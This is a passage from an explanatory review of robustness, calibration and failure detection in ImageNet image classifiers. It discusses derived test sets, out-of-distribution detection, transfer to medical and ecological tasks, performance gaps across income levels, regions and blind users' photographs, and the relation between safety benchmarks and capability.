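| ImageNet-1k, strong augmentation | 79.2% | 66.4% | 25.7% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-21k | 81.8% | 71.4% | 33.1% | 32.0% | 35.8% | 47.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet-21k, strong augmentation | 84.5% | 74.0% | 39.1% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
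| OpenAI's collection | 85.3% | 75.7% | 50.7% | 47.3% | 50.9% | 65.9% | 62.6% |
| LAION-2B | 85.5% | 75.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 55.4% | 68.8% | 63.0% |

The models first trained on web images do best on every test except ImageNet-C, although the LAION model also doesn't lead on ImageNet-A. The best model on ImageNet-C was trained with augmentations that include changes in brightness and contrast, which are among that test's corruptions.

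Fine-tuning on one dataset derived from ImageNet generally lowered accuracy on the others, and it most harmed the model with the largest and most varied pretraining set. A model that starts out more robust can therefore end up less robust than one pretrained on fewer images. Training only the last layer worked best for the LAION model. For others, it worked best to average the original model's weights with those of several fine-tuned versions, some of which were trained with a penalty for moving far from the original.

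These results do not show that large training sets are harmful in themselves. The group used the same learning rate for every model, and a rate that suits one set of weights may be too high for another. Most of the derived sets are also much smaller than ImageNet's training set, and Hwang and colleagues limit their claim to small datasets.

### Which test sets still separate models

The gap between the best and worst of the five transformers is 6 points on ImageNet and 9 on ImageNetV2, but 25 to 32 points on each of ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. ImageNetV2 therefore adds little to a ranking by ImageNet accuracy, while the other four can distinguish models that have similar ImageNet accuracy.

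The strongest models have little room left to improve on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Guo's results suggest this for ImageNet-A, and CLIP had reached 88.9% on ImageNet-R by 2021. CLIP had much more room to improve on ImageNet-Sketch, where it scored 60.2%, and ObjectNet, where it scored 72.3%, but stronger models have appeared since and have probably raised those scores.

Recent papers do not always show how much training data changes robustness scores, because many still test small, old models. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a CLIP model in 2026 that was released in 2021 and scores 14 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than the largest CLIP model released that year. A score labelled "CLIP" is hard to interpret without the model version, image resolution and class names used.

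ObjectNet is probably the most informative of these sets for models trained on web images. It consists of photographs, so training on many drawings gives a model no obvious advantage. Its makers also collected new images, and the licence forbids training on them. In the 2023 study, deleting the LAION images most similar to those in ObjectNet lowered CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

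## Confidence scores and objects outside the 1,000 classes

Accuracy under shift measures how often a model is right, but its users also need to know when it is likely to be wrong. A program that sorts wildlife-camera photographs can mislabel a fifth of them and still be useful if most of its mistakes have low confidence scores, because a person can check the low-scoring photographs. The program is much riskier if it gives high scores to its wrong answers.

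An ordinary classifier turns its 1,000 class scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and researchers usually take the highest one as the model's confidence. They test three abilities:

- Calibration: are answers with 80% confidence right about 80% of the time?
- Failure prediction: do wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones?
- Detection of unknown classes: do photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes get lower scores than photographs of ImageNet's own objects?

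A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If it gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify its mistakes.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

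Here is an invented example with 1,000 images and three bins:

| Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 500 | 95% | 87% | 8 points | 4.0 |

The expected calibration error is 1.0 + 3.0 + 4.0 = 8.0%. The model's average confidence over all images is 76.5% and its accuracy is 70.5%. This difference of 6 points is smaller than the calibration error because underconfidence in the first bin partly cancels overconfidence in the other two. Errors can also cancel within a bin, so the calibration error depends somewhat on the number of bins. Wrong labels distort it too, since they can make a model look overconfident when it is rightly sure of its answer.

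*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured this error for 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The error was 3.6% for the original version, 1.9% for one trained with AugMix and 41.3% for one trained with a newer recipe from the TorchVision software library. The TorchVision version is the most accurate of the three, at 80.9%.

A calibration error of 41.3% must come mostly from too little confidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model with 80.9% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 19.1 points on average. The training recipe probably causes the underconfidence, because it blends images and their labels and sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, both of which reduce the model's confidence.

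Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It divides all the class scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(score of k / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(score of j / T)

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67% at a temperature of T = 1, 51% at T = 2 and 87% at T = 0.5. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose T on labelled images held back for the purpose, which usually resemble the training images.

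### Calibration on corrupted images

A temperature T that suits clean photographs may not suit foggy ones. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), using ImageNet-C among other data. Calibration got worse as the corruptions became more severe, with every method they tried. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly altered images but did worse than other methods on strongly altered ones. Ensembles, which average the probabilities from several separately trained networks, did best overall, and about five networks seemed to be enough.

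Matthias Minderer and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Models without convolutions, such as vision transformers, were among the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened less under shift than that of older networks. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, so the group suggested architecture was a major cause.

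The models in Krumpl and colleagues' study share one architecture and one training set, yet their calibration errors on ordinary ImageNet images range from below 2% to 43.8%. The training recipe can therefore matter a great deal. Networks of different architectures usually differ in recipe as well, so differences between them may not be due to architecture alone.

### Refusing to answer

In selective classification, a model classifies an image only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the image to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of images the model classifies. A higher threshold lowers coverage and should raise accuracy on the images the model still classifies.

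The next table uses invented numbers. The model's confidence is at least 80% for 80% of its right answers, between 50% and 80% for 10% of them, and below 50% for the other 10%. For wrong answers, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. These shares are the same for clean and shifted images, but the model is right on 80% of the clean images and 40% of the shifted ones.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage, clean | Accuracy, clean | Coverage, shifted | Accuracy, shifted |
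|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 82% | 87.8% | 66% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 94.1% | 44% | 72.7% |

Someone who tests the model on clean images and sets the threshold at 80% would expect about 6% of the accepted answers to be wrong. On the shifted images, 27% are. The model's confidence in right answers and in wrong answers is unchanged, but more of its answers are wrong, and a fifth of the wrong ones still pass. The operator can see coverage fall from 68% to 44% without any labels and take it as a warning, but cannot work out from it the new accuracy or which threshold would restore the old one.

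AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the example, AUROC is 81% on both sets of images if ties within a confidence range count as half. A model can therefore keep the same AUROC under shift even when its confidence threshold fails badly.

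### Predicting failures on the derived test sets

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured failure prediction on several of the test sets from earlier sections. The table gives the AUROC of ordinary confidence for their five main models. The ImageNet-C column averages over all corruptions and strengths.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
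|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 84.3% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 85.6% | 82.7% | 82.2% | 68.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 85.5% | 83.7% | 81.8% | 69.8% |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 82.0% | 79.4% | 66.9% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 83.5% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 62.4% |

Except on ImageNet-A, AUROC falls by 1 to 7 points, much less than accuracy usually does on these sets. Confidence scores still separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although the confidence threshold may need to change.

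On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence is hardly better than chance at distinguishing its correct predictions from its wrong ones. The way the set was built probably explains part of this. It excludes every photograph for which a ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability above 15%, so another ResNet-50 is likely to have low confidence in the predictions it gets right.

#### A measure that still depends on accuracy

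Shin and Kim mainly report a different measure, based on the curve that shows the error rate among accepted answers at every level of coverage. The area under this curve is smaller when the model makes fewer mistakes, however well it ranks them. They therefore subtract the smallest area possible at the model's accuracy:

excess area = measured area − area with perfect ranking

The excess area under the curve of error rate against coverage is only partly comparable between models of different accuracy, although it has been described as comparable. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, starting with the most confident, and the excess is the model's area minus the area it would have if it ranked its answers perfectly. Let a be the model's accuracy. With perfect ranking, all accepted answers are right until coverage reaches a, after which the error rate at coverage c is 1 − a/c. The area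 is then 1 − a + a × ln(a). With random ranking, the error rate is 1 − a at every coverage, so the area is 1 − a and the excess is −a × ln(a). The excess is therefore 0.15 for a model with 5% accuracy and 0.36 for one with 30%, although both rank their answers at random.

This effect appears on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 has an excess area of 0.130 and ViT-B/16 has 0.236. The lower value makes ResNet-50 look better at predicting its failures, but its AUROC is clearly worse, at 55.4% against 68.4%. The excess area is safer for comparing two confidence scores on the same model, because accuracy is then fixed.

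#### A second score for unusual images

Confidence reduces everything the network has computed about an image to one number. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, tries to recover some of the lost information from the last hidden layer without retraining the network:

1. It removes the main directions in which the training images vary, because these mostly separate the classes and confidence already reflects them.
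2. It compares what is left with the same remainder for correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and measures the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. It converts both this distance and the ordinary confidence into ranks relative to correctly classified validation images.
4. It combines the two as w × ln(confidence rank) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality rank), where typicality is higher for smaller distances. The weight w comes from clean validation images and lies between 0.70 and 0.95 for the models tested.

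CANARY matched or improved on ordinary confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of model and shifted test set, measured by excess area. Most of the gains were very small. Averaged over the shifted sets, AUROC rose from 83.9% to 84.0% for ResNet-50 and from 83.2% to 84.1% for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain on a whole test set was 2.8 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 improved by a quarter of a point. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method cannot catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

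These gains are small partly because ordinary confidence is hard to beat. Most of the 18 existing alternatives tested, including several designed to detect unknown objects, were worse on average at predicting failures.

### Confident mistakes in CLIP-style models

The confidence of a CLIP-style model depends on how similar an image's vector is to the vectors of the class names. OpenAI's CLIP multiplies these similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so small differences have a large effect. If a photograph of an Alaskan malamute has a similarity of 0.30 with "husky" and 0.27 with "malamute", and all other classes are far behind, the odds for "husky" are exp(3), or about 20 to 1, which makes the model about 95% confident in the wrong answer.

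Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, argue that comparing images with text is a poor guide to errors, because the two kinds of vector occupy separate regions of the space. Their method also compares each image with labelled example images. It reduces the examples' vectors to 128 dimensions and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. For a new image, it calculates how well the vector fits the predicted class compared with the other classes, and averages this with the ordinary confidence score. The vector of a malamute misclassified as a husky should fit the husky distribution poorly.

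On ImageNet and four smaller datasets, this method raised AUROC for finding errors by 4% to 23% over the next best method. Lin and colleagues report that ten labelled images per class can be enough. Zero-shot classification is attractive because it needs no labelled images, and ten per class still means 10,000 for ImageNet.

### Objects from no known class

To let a supervised model decline when a photograph shows none of its classes, researchers add a detector with a score S and a threshold λ:

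treat image x as known if S(x) ≥ λ, and as unknown otherwise

The simplest score for detecting objects outside the 1,000 classes is the model's confidence in its prediction. Other scores measure how close the image's hidden-layer activations are to those of the training images. AUROC here is the probability that a random ImageNet image gets a higher score than a random image of an object outside the classes.

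A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unknown objects. For the AugMix-trained ResNet-50 in the study by Krumpl and colleagues, the average AUROC over 21 detectors and eight test sets was 89.7%. With thresholds that accept 95% of ImageNet's own images, the detectors also accepted an average of 41% of the images of unknown objects. If 100 of 10,000 incoming photographs showed unknown objects, a detector with these average rates would flag about 59 of them, along with 495 photographs of known objects.

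Detecting objects outside the 1,000 classes is a different task from coping with distribution shift. A cartoon of a lighthouse is unusual, but "lighthouse" is one of the classes, so a good detector should accept it. A detector that flags everything unusual would also reject many images that the model classifies correctly.

#### ImageNet-O and OpenOOD

"Natural Adversarial Examples" introduced both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, and used a similar method to select images that a model gets wrong. For ImageNet-O, it started with photographs from the larger ImageNet database whose classes are not among the 1,000, kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the 1,000, and selected good examples by eye. ResNet-50s therefore score low on this set partly because of how the images were chosen, as on ImageNet-A.

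OpenOOD is a software framework that runs many detectors on the same models and test sets. It groups the unknown images by how closely they resemble ImageNet's. "Near" sets contain objects similar to the known classes, while "far" sets include close-ups of textures and photographs of plants from iNaturalist. Krumpl and colleagues added two more groups, one with handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and one with synthetic images that imitate problems such as a broken sensor.

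#### Known objects in the "unknown" images

These tests assume that the unknown images contain no ImageNet objects. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (2023) and found severe problems in most of the sets then in use. In some, more than half of the images showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes. If a model recognises such an object and accepts the image, the test wrongly counts this as a mistake.

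Known objects mislabelled as unknown can greatly lower a detector's score. If half of a test set's "unknown" images show known objects, a detector that separates known from unknown perfectly will do no better than chance on those images. Its AUROC will be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. A detector that is worse at recognising known objects could score higher.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images from 64 classes. They checked every image for ImageNet objects. NINCO is now one of OpenOOD's near sets, and the synthetic images used by Krumpl and colleagues come from the same project. Results on older sets that nobody has cleaned are hard to interpret, especially when the best detectors differ by only a few points.

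### Does higher accuracy improve detection?

Earlier studies had mostly found that more accurate models are also better at detecting unknown objects. These studies compared networks of different architectures and sizes, often with only one or a few detectors, so it was unclear what caused the improvement. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and the training images fixed and varied only the training method. Their 56 models cover adversarial training, many kinds of data augmentation, pretraining without labels, and several modern recipes for high accuracy.

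Detection improved with accuracy among models up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38). The correlation was −0.08 above that level and 0.04 over all models. Most of the models below 76.2% had gone through adversarial training, so the rise may only reflect the harm that strong adversarial training does to both accuracy and detection. The correlation of −0.08 is also too weak to support strong conclusions about accuracy itself.

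The differences between individual models are more informative. The models in the next table are all more accurate than the original. The last two columns are averages over detectors and test sets. The last column gives the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. A1 and D are training recipes from timm, a library of image models.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unknown images accepted |
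|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 77.6% | 20.4% | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 18.8% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
| timm D | 80.0% | 3.0% | 83.5% | 57.3% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 8.7% | 84.7% | 57.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 41.3% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

AugMix and MixUp give almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 5.6 points. The most accurate model is the worst at detecting objects outside the 1,000 classes. Krumpl and colleagues found that methods such as MixUp and CutMix compress the values in the last hidden layer and narrow the range of the highest class scores, so the scores of known and unknown images overlap more. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection either, as timm D shows.

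The best detector depends on the model. The combination of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the model alone and 7% for the detector alone. The kind of unknown image accounted for another 34%. Several leading detectors, including SCALE and ReAct, worked best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, the model on which researchers usually develop detectors. Their published scores may therefore be too optimistic for models trained with newer recipes. The study covers only ResNet-50 in detail, though a preliminary check on vision transformers gave similar results.

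### Mistakes and unknown objects need different scores

Ideally, a single score would flag both doubtful answers and unknown objects. Krumpl and colleagues compared three detectors on both tasks. They included a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures an image's distance to training images in the last hidden layer, and GRAM, which checks whether patterns of activity throughout the network look typical.

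| AUROC for telling apart | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers on ImageNet | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| Rightly classified ImageNet images and unknown objects | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Wrongly classified ImageNet images and unknown objects | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |

Confidence is the best of the three at finding mistakes, but it often confuses unknown objects with known ones that the model has trouble classifying. GRAM separates unknown objects from known ones equally well whether or not the model classified the known ones correctly, but it is useless for predicting mistakes. Confidence's confusion of hard and unknown objects may not matter if a system sends every flagged image to a person, but it does matter if the system handles them differently, for example by asking for a better photograph of a hard object and adding a new class for an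 unknown one.

Detectors designed for unknown objects can do worse than chance at finding a classifier's mistakes. Shin and Kim tested ReAct, which caps unusually large values in the last hidden layer before calculating a score, on a ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe. On corrupted images its AUROC was about 25%, where chance is 50%, so wrong answers usually got higher scores than right ones. On ViT-B/16 it reached about 77%, well below the 86% of ordinary confidence.

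## From benchmark scores to deployed systems

Most of the test sets discussed so far use ImageNet's own classes. People who use image classifiers often need other classes, such as types of tumour or species of antelope, so they take a model trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own images. Choosing that model by its ImageNet accuracy works up to roughly 70% to 75%, but above that range, ImageNet accuracy has only weakly predicted performance on such tasks.

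### Fine-tuning on practical tasks

Earlier research had found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better after fine-tuning on 12 other datasets, but all 12 consisted of images from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets that experts had assembled for a particular use. On each dataset, they fine-tuned 19 models, from AlexNet to recent convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. They tuned the training settings for every model so that a badly chosen learning rate would not make a good architecture look bad.

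Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results. Among the models above 70%, the relation was much weaker:

| Task | Measure | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal images | Weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | Macro F1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
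| Melanoma in skin photographs | AUROC | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement with clinicians' grades beyond what chance would produce. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. All measures are on a scale up to 100. Models with ten more points of ImageNet accuracy scored about one point higher on the camera-trap photographs and almost no higher on the cassava leaves.

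A flat line can also mean that a task is nearly solved, as with the satellite images, on which every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. On the retinal images, there was still room to improve. With stronger augmentation, larger images and more training data, Fang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.896 with a ResNet-50 and 0.890 with the deeper ResNet-152, which has higher ImageNet accuracy. The winner of a public competition on the same dataset reached 0.936.

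With at most 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 before chance is unlikely to explain it, and none of the six does. Higher ImageNet accuracy could therefore still bring a moderate benefit on some tasks. For melanoma, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was stronger when models were scored by accuracy instead of AUROC.

The weak relation also applies mainly to changes of architecture. CLIP models, which were trained on far more varied images, did better than the earlier models on at least four of the six tasks. For four tasks, a model's average result on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did. Someone choosing a model for a new practical task may therefore learn more from its results on a few other practical tasks than from its ImageNet accuracy.

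*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) later tested 46 pretrained models, including newer ones, on nine ecological tasks, such as recognising individual beluga whales and classifying animal behaviour in drone videos. Stevens left the models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their features. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average score. The rank correlation was 0.55 across all models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet, though the 95% interval for the second figure was wide (0.15 to 0.65).

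Stevens uses these correlations to estimate the chance that, of two models, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the ecological tasks. He gets 22% for all models and about 30% for those scoring above 75% on ImageNet. His formula, (1 − ρ)/2, is exact for Kendall's τ, but he applies it to Spearman's ρ, which is usually larger. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chances are closer to 31% and 36%.

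DINOv2 and AIMv2 both score 86.7% on ImageNet, but they average 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecological tasks. ImageNet accuracy is still somewhat informative, since SigLIP 2 scores highest on both ImageNet and the ecological average. Some of the disagreement between the two measures is probably noise. All the models listed score below 10% on the whale and plankton tasks, although a specialised method reaches 66.5% on the whales.

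### New hospitals, regions and cameras

Fang and colleagues tested their camera-trap models on photographs from the same locations as the training images. But in practice, ecologists put up new cameras and hospitals adopt systems trained elsewhere. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts, six of them image datasets.

Some of the datasets use separate locations for training and testing. The wildlife dataset has about 203,000 photographs from 323 cameras, and the test cameras are not used in training. Lighting, angle, vegetation and the frequency of each species vary between cameras. The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from five hospitals. Models that were equally accurate at the training hospitals differed widely in accuracy at a new one.

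In other datasets, the same groups appear in training and testing, but some are rare in training. The satellite dataset includes far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Models learn to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use from images taken before 2013, and are tested on images from 2016 or later. A model with standard training correctly classified 55.3% of the test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. WILDS uses the accuracy for the worst region, in this case Africa, as the model's score because an average over regions would partly hide the failure.

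Existing training methods for distribution shift did not close the gaps. Koh and colleagues also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images, so a gain on one shift may not carry over to another.

WILDS includes only datasets on which a distribution shift lowers accuracy substantially. Koh and colleagues also examined several shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations, and left them out. The benchmark is good for comparing remedies, but it can't show how often a change of location lowers accuracy, and its average drop would overstate the risk for a randomly chosen application.

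### Homes in different countries

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each household's monthly income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra et al., 2019) used it to test commercial recognition services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with a ResNet-101 trained on public data. Annotators judged whether any of a system's top five answers matched the item.

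All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Average accuracy was about 10 points lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was at least 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Each income group had about 2,370 photographs, so the income gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Five of the services identified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food, while most gave bathroom-related answers for soap in a British home. Objects in the same class can look different or appear in different surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) lists how photographs from low-income and high-income homes differ. The main differences were colour, shape and texture for nappies, and shape, pose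 and background for kitchen sinks.

DeVries and colleagues suggest that training data contribute to the gap. ImageNet and similar datasets contain few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers usually used English words to search for images. A Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns very different pictures from the same search in English. Part of the gap may also come from the labels. Some Dollar Street classes describe what an object is for, so "refrigerators" can include pots that a family uses to keep things cool. The annotators all lived in the United States. The study tested the February 2019 versions of the services, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current products.

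#### Whether better models narrow the gap

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a newer set of household photographs from six regions. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with 0.53 extra points on Dollar Street, compared with 1.18 on ImageNetV2, 1.46 on ObjectNet and 1.50 on ImageNet-R. Models improved on the household photographs, but more slowly than on the other three test sets.

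The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates in the two regions, and higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict a smaller gap.

Some of the widening of the gap on Dollar Street could happen even if Africa's photographs stayed equally hard relative to Europe's. Accuracy on Dollar Street is low, and a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. Suppose accuracy in the two regions follows the example line used earlier for effective robustness. A model with 10% accuracy in Europe would have about 5% in Africa, a gap of 5 percentage points. A model with 50% in Europe would have 36% in Africa, a gap of 14 points. The gap nearly triples, although the relation between the regions has not changed.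 People in Africa would still get a service that lags further behind Europe's in absolute terms.

Richards and colleagues tried several remedies. Most of the augmentation methods they tested made the gap slightly smaller on one dataset and larger on the other. (AugMix helped a little on both.) Larger models and larger training sets did not reliably reduce it. The clearest improvement came from retraining only the last layer of a vision transformer on photographs from Dollar Street:

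| Vision transformer | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
| Last layer retrained | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

The jump from 23.5% to 76.8% probably exaggerates the benefit of more representative photographs, because retraining also teaches the model what the Dollar Street labels mean. Before retraining, the group had to match ImageNet's classes to Dollar Street's. The improvement on GeoDE is better evidence, because retraining used none of its photographs. It also suggests that the network already computed much of the information it needed, but that its last layer used it poorly.

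### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people sometimes photograph an object and send the picture to a helper or an app that can identify it. They cannot check the framing or focus, so the photographs contain real versions of the corruptions that ImageNet-C simulates. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced a test set of 8,900 such photographs covering 200 ImageNet classes. Three crowd workers labelled most of the images, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any object that the majority found.

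The 100 models tested were 15.7 to 42.3 points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet. The most accurate model, a vision transformer called VOLO, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. Image quality explains only part of the drop. VOLO classified 51.8% of the photographs with a recorded flaw correctly, and 59.7% of those that annotators had marked as free of flaws, which is still 27 points below its ImageNet accuracy. The photographs may also show other kinds of objects, more clutter or unusual angles, and the mix of classes differs from ImageNet's.

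Among the flaws, obstructed and rotated views were associated with the largest accuracy losses, about 17.5 and 14.6 points, compared with 6 points for blur. The figure for obstructed views comes from only 169 photographs. Neither flaw is among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Each one-point gain on ImageNet-C was associated with a gain of 0.56 points on the flawed photographs. Methods designed to improve robustness gave practically no effective robustness on these photographs, while training on more data gave an average of 3.7 points.

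The test set is probably easier than the pictures blind people send. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari chose candidate photographs for which at least two of five human-written captions contained the same class name. This would have excluded most pictures too blurred or badly framed for people to name the object.

CLIP-style models have a similar weakness. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) compares 25 of them on two sets of photographs by blind and low-vision people and two sets of web images. Average accuracy was 15.0 points lower on the users' photographs. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for a large model trained on LAION-2B to 22.8 for a smaller one. On uncluttered photographs, the models recognised 58.9% of ordinary objects but only 36.5% of objects specific to disabled people. A model with a higher average score could therefore still perform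 poorly on some of the things these users most need to identify.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Higher accuracy often improves scores on robustness tests, so developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and proposes a way to detect benchmarks that make it possible. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on ImageNet-A, co-wrote the paper.

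For language models, they take scores on 12 tests of general ability, rescale each test to the same mean and spread, and find the direction in which the models differ most. A model's position along that direction is its capability score. They then calculate

capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, between capability score and safety score

They reverse measures such as calibration error, so that a higher safety score is always better. For image models, they use ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. They call a correlation below 40% low, and note for comparison that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college-admission tests correlate at 81.5%.

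| Measure on image models | Models | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 63 adversarially trained | 97.9% |
| Accuracy under worst-case perturbations | 63 adversarially trained | −41.8% |
| Brier score | 44 standard | 98.5% |
| Calibration error | 44 standard | 15.2% |

The perturbations came from projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. No colour value could change by more than 8/255 of its range. Among these models, those with higher accuracy on unaltered images tended to be less robust to the attack.

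The Brier score and calibration error are both supposed to measure whether confidence is trustworthy, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. In its simplest form it is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

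The Brier score is the sum of these two averages, which both group answers by confidence, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model always has 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its score is 0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Another always has 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time, so it is miscalibrated by 10 points. Its score is 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The second model has the better Brier score, although only the first has trustworthy confidence. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend calibration error for comparing models, and accept the Brier score for comparing methods on a single model.

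The 97.9% for ImageNet-A depends heavily on which models were compared, and all 63 had gone through adversarial training. The relation between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy can be very different for models trained on other data. For example, OpenAI's CLIP only matches an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet but is far ahead of it on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A therefore measures something beyond ImageNet accuracy when training data differ, even if it adds little within a group of similar models.

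#### When capability is enough

One can reply that a property that improves with capability still matters for safety. Higher accuracy on blurred photographs, whether from a special robustness method or a larger model, helps a blind person find out if a bottle contains medicine. A high correlation between capability and robustness is then good news, because ordinary progress will probably improve robustness too.

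Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models grow. They also warn that more capable systems can do more harm if misused, so a better score on one safety property does not mean that total risk has fallen.

A correlation also does not show whether the best model is good enough. If models rank in the same order on ImageNet and on photographs taken by blind people, ImageNet accuracy will identify the best one, but that model may still get four in ten photographs wrong, so its users need to know its accuracy on those photographs. They also need a separate measure when a property does not follow accuracy, as with calibration error and robustness to worst-case perturbations, or when average accuracy can rise while one group of users falls further behind. Showing that a method adds robustness beyond what higher accuracy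 brings requires a measure such as effective robustness.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

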